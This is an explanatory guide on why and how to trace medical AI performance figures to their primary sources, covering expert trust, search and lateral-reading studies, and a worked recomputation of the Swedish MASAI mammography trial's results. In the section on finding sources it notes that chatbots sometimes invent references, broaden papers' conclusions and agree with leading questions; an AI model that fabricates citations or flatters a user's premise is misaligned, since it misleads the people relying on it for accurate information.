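The claim that a figure is informative only with its conditions is slightly too strong. Even without them, "95% accurate" is weak evidence in a system's favour, because developers of poor systems have fewer high scores to advertise. But readers can't tell a good system from a useless one by the number alone. In the screening example, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99.4% accurate. To justify tracing a figure, it is enough that a missing condition can overturn a reader's conclusion.

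About one quotation in six in medical papers contains an error, though the rate for medical AI figures is unknown. A writer can also copy a number correctly but leave out which patients it describes.

A reader usually can't work out a condition that a retelling leaves out, because the retelling would fit many different studies. The primary source may not supply the condition either, since many papers and most of the FDA's public summaries omit important details. Even then, the reader learns from tracing the figure that the public record can't support the claim.

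The premise about care is a value judgement, and one could object that the duty belongs to whoever published the number. But anyone who repeats a figure gives others a reason to believe it, and most of them won't check it either.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that there is no easier way to learn the conditions. Sometimes a reporter has already named the measure, the patients and the comparator, and for most purposes a reader can rely on that account.

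### Trusting experts

Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues that trusting them is rational even when the listener could not follow the evidence, as long as the listener has good reasons to believe that they have good reasons. A layperson who insists on judging everything independently will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

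On this view, it may seem pointless for a newspaper reader to look up the study. But Hardwig adds that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, and a reader can check this by tracing the figure. The researchers who followed the references for claims about physician suicide never reached such a person. Even when the chain is sound, the reader still has to trust the people who did the counting, so tracing is a way of relying on experts.

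Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and past track records. Agreement is the easiest to misjudge. In Goldman's Bayesian analysis, the weight of one source X that asserts a claim H is the ratio

P(X asserts H | H is true) / P(X asserts H | H is false).

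Agreement from a second source Y multiplies this by

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H is false).

If Y would repeat X just as readily when H is false, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing.

Suppose a press release is four times as likely to contain a given figure if the figure is correct as if it is wrong, and a reader starts with even odds. After reading the release, the reader should be 80% confident in the figure. Ten news stories that copy the release should not change that confidence, but one equally reliable independent measurement would raise it to 94%. A reader who mistook the ten copies for independent measurements would put the odds at more than four million to one.

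### Tracing and appraising

Another objection is that lay readers may misunderstand a scientific paper and become overconfident. Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, describe a crisis of expertise in which laypeople dismiss specialists and take advice from non-experts. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, argues that on expert topics, amateurs are less likely to reach the truth by doing their own research than by accepting what experts say, and cites evidence that novices quickly become overconfident.

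Levy does approve of "shallow research", which means consulting reliable sources written for non-experts to find out whom to believe. Tracing goes a little further because the reader opens the paper, but it still leaves judging the science to scientists. The reader checks that the paper exists and contains the number, and finds out what the number measures and in whom. Appraising the paper is harder and usually takes training, because it means deciding whether the researchers chose suitable patients and a sound reference standard.

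The two are not always easy to separate. Telling an AUC from an accuracy figure takes some learning, and even the biotechnology news site GEN confused them. In Levy's example of a school experiment, a student whose measurements contradict Hooke's law should suspect the measurements before the law. Likewise, a reader who seems to have found a fatal flaw in a paper should first suspect a misreading and look for what specialists have written about it.

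A systematic review is often a better guide than any single study, particularly to how well a whole class of systems performs. This is an objection to relying on one study rather than to tracing, since readers can trace a figure to a review too. They also can't use a review to check whether a company has quoted its own test correctly.

The primary source may also be wrong or contain spin. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. The study's title, *Evaluation of Conflict of Interest in Economic Analyses of New Drugs Used in Oncology*, shows that the reports were about the drugs' economics, which Goldman's account leaves out. Tracing can't correct a biased result, but papers usually state who paid for the research, which retellings often omit.

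Some figures have no public source, like the AUC that Epic gave in a video call for its second sepsis model. A writer can still say so, for example by attributing the figure to the company and adding that it has not published the test. Dismissing Epic's figure as false would have been a mistake, because some outside results were better.

### Whether searching makes matters worse

Checking could also backfire. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments with American participants between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants rated popular news articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the study used their most common verdict as the reference standard.

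In two of the experiments, the researchers randomly chose some participants to search online before rating an article. In the other three, each participant rated an article, searched, and rated it again. The table shows how searching changed the share of "true" ratings, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with others | +5.7 | +7.2 |
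| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same design, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same design, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Searchers compared with others, search results recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The 5.7-point rise in the first experiment is also a 19% relative increase, from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to "false".

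Searching made people more likely to believe both true and false articles. If judging an article "true" counts as a positive test result, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, as happens when someone lowers a test's threshold.

Poor search results may explain much of the effect. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable news sites, but not among those whose results came only from very reliable sites. This doesn't prove that the results caused the belief, because people who search differently may also differ in other ways.

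The search terms mattered too. When participants pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article warning of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included both words returned an unreliable result, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did.

The reference standard was imperfect, as it often is in medicine. The fact-checkers' agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict did not depend on a single fact-checker, the effect had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. Its 104 participants rated misleading videos as less credible after searching, though they had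 not found them very credible beforehand.

Still, these experiments are a good reason not to check a figure by searching for it online and counting the pages that agree. A search for "four times more accurate than doctors" tends to return more stories that use the phrase. Tracing the figure requires finding its primary source, however many headlines repeat it.

### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers search more selectively. They use lateral reading, leaving an unfamiliar page early to find out what other sources report about it. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* summarises an experiment in which Stanford researchers tested lessons in this skill with about 500 high school students, randomising groups rather than individuals. Andrews (2022) reports in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that after six 50-minute lessons, students did twice as well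 as before on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half the possible points. Google's charitable arm paid for the study.

Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 experiments on teaching people to assess sources. The average improvement was 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading had the largest effects. But results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anything from small and negative to very large and positive.

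The benefits may not last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 2,666 German adults in which lateral reading and a strategy for checking specific claims both brought small improvements, some possibly due to chance. After two weeks, the groups no longer differed detectably. Neither strategy backfired, which suggests that guided searching avoids the problem Aslett and colleagues found. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that short lessons had no long-term effect on 459 Swedish students.

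Brief tips on lateral reading help even less. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, showed British participants imitation Facebook posts about science. In the experiment with unfamiliar sources, 64.6% judged a post's validity correctly without help and 66.2% did after reading the tips, a difference that could be due to chance. Paying people for correct answers raised the share to 71.2%, which suggests that motivation matters at least as much as technique.

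Lateral reading has a more basic limit for medical AI figures, because many of the distorted ones come from respectable outlets. A reader who looked up GEN would find that it is an established biotechnology news site and might then believe that Google's system had "an accuracy of 94%". People are also less likely to check sources they trust. Among participants who had received the tips in Panizza and colleagues' other experiment, 20% used the techniques on posts from unknown sources, but only 6.7% did when they trusted the source.

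The closest test of tracing comes from a Canadian school programme that taught 2,278 students to investigate sources, check claims and trace information to its original context. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues report in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* that the students used these strategies more afterwards. The programme taught all three skills together, so its results can't show what tracing contributed. No experiment seems to have tested whether tracing gives people more accurate beliefs about medical AI.

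### An unsourced figure that happens to be right

Suppose a columnist writes, without a reference, that an AI finds 80% of cancers. The columnist is misremembering another system's score, but this system's sensitivity also happens to be 80%. A reader who believes the column now has a true belief, so it is fair to ask what tracing the figure could add.

Tracing the figure would give the reader a reason to believe it. If the sensitivity had been 55%, the columnist would have written the same sentence and the reader would have believed it just as firmly. The reader also doesn't know which patients or which version of the system the 80% describes, so they can't tell when it stops applying.

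A missing reference matters less if the speaker is a known authority. Hardwig imagines an expert in cancer research saying that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. The expert cites no studies, but the listener, unlike the columnist's reader, has good reason to think that the speaker knows the relevant studies.

Concluding that an unsourced figure is false would be just as wrong. If 70 of every 100 unsourced figures were correct, someone who called them all false would be wrong 70 times. "Unsourced" describes the evidence a reader has, not whether the figure is correct. A person who always treats a missing source as proof that a figure is false is close to what the Reuters Institute (2026) calls "epistemic nihilism", the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted. It is better to leave the question open until someone finds the measurement.

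### Tracing only unwelcome figures

Suppose a reader who thinks medical AI is overrated comes across 100 figures favorable to it and 100 unfavorable ones, with 30 wrong in each group. The reader traces all the favorable figures and discards the 30 wrong ones, but accepts every unfavorable figure without checking.

Each of these checks was done honestly and gave the right answer. But the reader now has 70 figures in favour of AI and 100 against, so 59% of the evidence seems negative, although the correct figures are evenly divided. Someone who had traced nothing would have kept more wrong figures but seen a fairer balance. An enthusiast who traced only the unfavourable figures would be misled by the same amount in the other direction.

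The same thing happens in verification bias, where each biopsy may be accurate but the choice of whom to biopsy distorts the total. The remedy is to choose which figures to trace by how much depends on them, before considering whether they are welcome. Someone who looks up the comparator behind "four times better than doctors" should also look up the questions behind "chatbots are wrong half the time".

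### How much checking is enough

Tracing takes time, and people rarely spend much on a single claim. The median participant in Panizza and colleagues' experiments took 33 seconds to judge a post when given neither tips nor payment. Tracing is worth the effort if

chance that the figure is wrong × cost of relying on it > cost of tracing.

If the chance of error is 17% and tracing takes 15 minutes, tracing saves time on average when a mistake would waste more than about an hour and a half. This assumes that tracing would reveal the mistake. If tracing revealed only half of all mistakes, the threshold would be about three hours.

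A casual reader who will soon forget the number is far below either threshold. For someone addressing the public, small losses of time add up across the audience. The post about doctors being "officially cooked" had more than 31,000 views, so an error that wasted one second per view would have wasted over eight hours in total. A hospital that buys the wrong system loses much more, and its patients may too.

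| Use of the figure | What to do first | If the trail runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Casual reading | Notice whether the story names a study and a comparator | Remember the general claim, not the number |
| Public argument, such as an article, speech or post | Trace the figure and state the conditions that affect its meaning, whichever side it helps | Leave the number out, or say that its source could not be found |
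| Clinical or policy decision | Trace it, have someone with training appraise the study, and look for systematic reviews and tests on similar patients | Give the number no weight, and ask the developer for the counts or run a local test |

Even a casual reader has reason to take more care with a figure they might act on, for example by skipping a doctor's appointment because a chatbot is supposedly 95% accurate. A doctor has no time to trace a figure during a consultation, so the people who choose a hospital's AI tools need to do it beforehand.

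## How to trace and check a figure

Tracing a figure takes a web browser and a calculator. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a good example because its papers give enough numbers to recompute the main results, and journalists have reported those results both correctly and incorrectly.

### Write down the exact claim

Copy the claim word for word, with the date and the name of whoever made it, since even a careful paraphrase can change the meaning. Then note what the number measures, which people it covers, which AI system was used and whom the system was compared with. Leave a blank for anything the claim doesn't include.

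Farrant (2026) reported in the Euronews article *AI may help detect aggressive breast cancers earlier, researchers say* that, over two years, the group screened with AI had 11 fewer interval cancers than the group screened without it, which Farrant described as "a 12 percent reduction". An interval cancer is a breast cancer that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a screening that did not detect it. The article describes the participants as nearly 100,000 Swedish women aged 40 to 80 and the comparator as two radiologists. It doesn't name the AI system or give a confidence interval, so those entries stay blank for now.

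### Find the first report of the measurement

Most news stories include a researcher's name, a journal, a hospital or the number of participants, which are better search terms than the percentage or the headline.

| Where to look | What it is good for |
|---|---|
| PubMed | Abstracts of medical papers, with links to corrections and retractions |
| Europe PMC | Free full texts and many preprints |
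| Google Scholar | Papers outside medicine, free copies, and later papers that cite a study |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | What a trial's researchers planned to measure |
| The FDA's device databases | Public summaries of devices sold in the US |
| Retraction Watch Database | Retracted papers |
| Wayback Machine | Company pages that have since changed or disappeared |

Farrant mentions *The Lancet* and quotes a researcher, Jessie Gommers. Searching PubMed for "Gommers" and "interval cancer" should lead to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). If a journal charges for the full text, the researchers' university may offer a free copy or at least the abstract, and authors will often send the paper on request.

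This paper is not the first source for every MASAI figure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, sets out the trial's three analyses.

| Analysis | Women | Main results, AI-supported against standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, 2023 | 80,033 | 6.1 against 5.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women, 44.3% fewer readings |
| Detection, 2025 | 105,915 | 6.4 against 5.0 cancers detected per 1,000 women, 44.2% fewer readings |
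| Interval cancers, 2026 | 105,915 | 1.55 against 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, sensitivity 80.5% against 73.8% |

The widely quoted 44% comes from the earlier analyses and does not appear in the abstract of the 2026 paper. Searching for a trial's registration number is a quick way to find all its publications. This trial's number, NCT04838756, appears in the abstracts of both later papers.

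Sánchez rightly traced every number found in another review to its primary source before using it. Sánchez's review still contains a small error. It gives 105,934 as the number of women after 19 exclusions, but that is the number before them.

A chatbot can help when a claim offers few clues. Asking which studies measured the thing in question, and requesting a title, authors, journal and DOI (a permanent identifier for a document) for each, works better than asking "Is it true that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%?", which invites the chatbot to agree.

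A chatbot's answer is best treated as a suggestion of where to look. Chatbots sometimes invent references and often broaden a paper's conclusions, so the reader should check that the DOI leads to a paper with the same title, then find the number in the paper itself. Asking the chatbot for the exact sentence that contains the figure also helps. If that sentence isn't in the paper, the reader should disregard the answer.

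### Match the number, the measure and the patients

The number in a headline may appear in the paper in another form. The abstract by Gommers and colleagues gives the two interval cancer rates and their ratio, 0.88, which means a 12% reduction, but it doesn't contain "12%". A search for "0.88" can also fail, because *The Lancet* prints decimal points as raised dots.

The next step is to find any missing details. The abstract is a good place to start, but the methods section and the main results table usually contain more of what a reader needs. For example, the abstract of the 2026 paper gives neither the name of the AI system nor the total number of interval cancers. The abstract of the 2025 paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), identifies the system as Transpara version 1.7.0, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint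 Medical.

- Patients: women in Sweden's national screening programme, at four sites in the southwest of the country, with a median age of about 54.
- Index test: radiologists working with Transpara, which sorted the mammograms into those for one reading and those for two, and highlighted suspicious areas.
- Comparator: two radiologists reading each mammogram without AI.
- Reference standard: cancers found at screening, plus interval cancers diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

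The second entry matters most when retelling the result. Radiologists made the final decision about every woman, so 80.5% is the sensitivity of AI-supported screening, not of Transpara alone. Farrant makes this clear, but also writes that only one radiologist reviewed the AI-supported scans. Hernstrom and colleagues counted 61,248 readings for 53,043 women in that group, so some women's scans must have been read more than once.

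### Recompute what the counts allow

The 2025 paper reports 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. For interval cancers, the 2026 abstract has only rates, but multiplying each rate by the size of its group recovers the counts:

1.55 / 1,000 × 53,043 = 82 and 1.76 / 1,000 × 52,872 = 93.

No other whole numbers would round to those rates. The 2025 paper also reports that radiologists called back 1,110 women for further tests in the group screened with AI and 1,027 in the group screened without it. If each cancer is counted as one woman, subtracting the cancers found from these totals gives the number of false alarms, and the two-by-two table for each group can be rebuilt.

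| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (true positives) | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (false negatives) | 82 | 93 |
| Called back without cancer (false positives) | 772 | 765 |
| Cleared, no cancer diagnosed (true negatives) | 51,851 | 51,752 |
| Sensitivity | 338 / 420 = 80.5% | 262 / 355 = 73.8% |
| Specificity | 51,851 / 52,623 = 98.5% | 51,752 / 52,517 = 98.5% |
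| Positive predictive value | 338 / 1,110 = 30.5% | 262 / 1,027 = 25.5% |
| Accuracy | 52,189 / 53,043 = 98.4% | 52,014 / 52,872 = 98.4% |

The sensitivities and specificities match the published ones. The last row shows why it is worth calculating more than one measure. Someone could truthfully write that AI made no difference to accuracy and leave out that sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points.

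A second check uses in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Subtracting the invasive interval cancers, 75 in the AI group and 89 in the standard group, from the recovered totals of 82 and 93 leaves 7 and 4 in situ. Screening found 68 and 45 in situ cancers, so its sensitivity for this type was 68/75 (90.7%) with AI and 45/49 (91.8%) without. Allegretto reports the same percentages in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, so the recovered totals are consistent with figures that were not used to derive them.

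When a recomputed figure doesn't match the published one, the most likely reasons are innocent. The researchers may have excluded some patients, counted tumours instead of people, or adjusted the result for age. A footnote may explain the difference, so it makes sense to look for one before suspecting a mistake. If there isn't one, the reader can write to the corresponding author.

### Check what the reference standard misses

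The tens of thousands of women whose mammograms looked normal didn't have biopsies, so the researchers used interval cancers as a stand-in for the cancers that screening had missed. This method wrongly counts some fast-growing tumours that weren't detectable on the day of the screening, and it leaves out cancers that were on the mammogram but caused no symptoms for years.

Lange, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Test sensitivity in a prospective cancer screening program*, call the result "empirical sensitivity" to distinguish it from true sensitivity, the share of existing cancers that a test finds. For an American figure of 87% for digital mammography, their model gives a true sensitivity of 82% if the silent period, when cancers are detectable but not yet causing symptoms, lasts 3.6 years on average. A longer silent period lowers the estimate. Etzioni, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity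 Measures in Studies of Cancer Early Detection Biomarkers*, also find that empirical sensitivity overestimates true sensitivity when the silent period is long compared with the time between screenings.

MASAI's 80.5% and 73.8% may therefore both be too high. The difference between them is safer to rely on than either number alone, because MASAI randomly assigned women to the two groups and used the same reference standard for both.

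However, overdiagnosis could affect the difference. An overdiagnosed cancer would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding it exposes her to treatment and does her no good, but it raises the sensitivity by adding one to both the numerator and the denominator. Andersen, Törnberg and colleagues (2014), in *A simple way to measure the burden of interval cancers*, warn that comparing programmes by the share of cancers that appear between rounds favours the one with more overdiagnosis.

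If 5% of the 420 cancers in the AI group were overdiagnosed, removing those 21 would lower the group's sensitivity from 80.5% to 79.4%. Andersen and colleagues consider 1% to 5% realistic, based on programmes in Denmark and Florence, though other researchers have published higher estimates. In the extreme case where all 76 additional cancers found with AI were overdiagnosed, removing them would lower sensitivity to 76.2% (262/344) and eliminate most of the advantage over standard screening.

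That extreme case is unlikely, since 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, concludes that the extra detections suggest a real benefit "rather than overdiagnosis". This goes further than the trial can support, because small invasive tumours can also be overdiagnosed and, as Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor breast cancer deaths.

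Doctors have so far diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group. If AI merely finds cancers earlier, that gap should shrink in later screening rounds as doctors find the same cancers in the standard group. If the gap persists, overdiagnosis becomes a more plausible explanation. The research team told Allegretto that it plans to study the next round.

### Keep a study's figures apart

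MASAI produced several percentages, and attaching one of them to the wrong result makes a false statement.

| Result | Counts, AI against standard | A false statement made by swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 29% higher rate of cancer detection at screening | 338 against 262 cancers | "AI cut interval cancers by 29%" |
| 12% lower rate of interval cancers, not statistically significant | 82 against 93 cancers | "AI screening found 12% more cancers" |
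| 44% lower reading workload | 61,248 against 109,692 readings | "AI screening found 44% more cancers" |
| 80.5% sensitivity | 338 of 420 cancers | "80.5% of the women called back had cancer" (it was 30.5%) |

The 12% needs the most care. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The upper end of the interval, 18% more, is within that margin, so the trial met its main goal. It showed that AI-supported screening doesn't lead to many more interval cancers, but it's still uncertain whether it leads to fewer.

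Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, writes of "significant decreases" in interval cancer rates, although the p-value was 0.41. A writer who wants to report a statistically significant result from the 2026 Lancet paper can use the difference in sensitivity (p = 0.031).

Allegretto's headline, that AI "finds more interval cancers", can't be right, because an interval cancer is by definition one that screening did not find. The article correctly reports a 12% reduction in these cancers, but its table labels the counts of invasive interval cancers, 89 and 75, as rates per 1,000 women. A rate of 89 per 1,000 would mean about 4,700 such cancers in the standard group.

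Burge (2026) reports in *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection rate* that women who had an AI-assisted mammogram were "12% less likely to be diagnosed with breast cancer" in the years after it. This is accurate for interval cancers, although it omits the uncertainty, but a quick reader could conclude that AI prevents cancer. When cancers found at screening are also counted, women in the AI group were 18% more likely to be diagnosed.

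The position paper correctly notes that the 12% was not significant, but it gives the rise in sensitivity as "6.7%" when the rise was 6.7 percentage points, or about 9% in relative terms.

The 44% is a reduction in the number of readings, not in hours. In its account of the interim analysis, Springer Medicine quotes the researchers: "the actual time saved was not measured". They estimated that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 months less, assuming 50 examinations an hour with or without AI. If radiologists take longer to read a mammogram that AI has marked, they save less than 44% of their reading time.

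### Look for corrections, later versions and independent tests

Check the paper's page on the journal's website, or its PubMed record, for corrections and retractions. If the figure comes from a preprint, look for a journal version and compare the numbers.

The next step is to check whether the AI has changed since the study. The women in MASAI had their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022, so a clinic with a newer version of Transpara should ask ScreenPoint for tests of that version. The newer version may well be better, but MASAI didn't test it.

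Independent tests show how far a result applies elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI led to 1.04 times as many cancers being detected (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). In AI-STREAM, a South Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review pools the three results into a ratio of 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55) but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. Quoting MASAI's 29% as the general effect of AI in mammography therefore means choosing the highest of the three results.

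The comparator also limits where the result applies. Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Hall that American mammograms don't routinely get a second reading, and that MASAI covered only one round of screening. A much larger trial in England, announced in November 2026, is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

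### Restate the claim with its conditions

After these steps, the Euronews claim could read: "In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 338 breast cancers at screening, compared with 262 found by pairs of radiologists without it. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance." A writer with room for only one sentence could keep the first, since it has the stronger result.

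Both sentences are favourable to AI. MASAI is among the best evidence for any medical AI, and a restatement listing only its uncertainties would mislead readers as badly as the claim that "AI prevents cancer".

### When the trail ends without a measurement

Suppose a hospital director tells a local newspaper that the hospital's new AI is "92% accurate" at finding fractures. The director took the figure from the manufacturer's brochure, which cites "internal data". PubMed has no study of the product, and the FDA's summary gives no accuracy figure.

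Before giving up, it is worth searching for the product's earlier names, for other forms of the number (such as an error rate of 8%), and in the language of the country where the company is based. An archived copy of the company's website may include a reference that the current one lacks. After that, the quickest route is to ask the person who made the claim. A short message is more likely to get an answer than a long one:

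- Which document reports this measurement, and may I see it?
- What is the 92% a percentage of?
- How many patients were in the test, and how did you establish who had a fracture?
- Which version of the system did you test?

A partial answer can still be useful. If the manufacturer replies that the system was right about 46 of 50 X-rays, the 92% is genuine, but the usual formula gives a confidence interval from about 84% to nearly 100%. If the manufacturer adds that 25 of the 50 patients had fractures, the sensitivity must be at least 84%, because even if all four errors were missed fractures, the system found the other 21.

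If no one answers, the newspaper can leave the number out or print it and say that the data behind it are unpublished: "The hospital puts the system's accuracy at 92%, citing unpublished data from the manufacturer." That sentence is true even if the figure is wrong. An unsuccessful search for the source doesn't support the claim that "there is no evidence that the system works."

Readers should then leave the number out of any comparison or calculation. Those who would have trusted the director's judgment anyway can still believe that the system seems to work well, about as firmly as if the director had said so without a percentage.

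Sometimes the cited paper exists but doesn't contain the figure. The writer may have cited the wrong paper by the same team, so it's worth checking the team's other publications. If the figure isn't there either, it's best to say that the cited paper doesn't report it and to quote what the paper does report.

### Checklist

1. What exactly does the claim say, and who made it, when?
2. Which document first reported the measurement?
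3. Does that document contain the number, or results from which it follows?
4. What does the number measure, and out of how many people or cases?
5. Who were the patients, and how common was the condition among them?
6. How did the researchers decide who had the condition, and which cases could that method miss?
7. Whom or what did they compare the AI with, and under what conditions?
8. Which version of the AI did they test, and who was using it?
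9. Do the counts give the same figure, and how wide is its confidence interval?
10. Has anyone corrected, retracted, updated or repeated the study?
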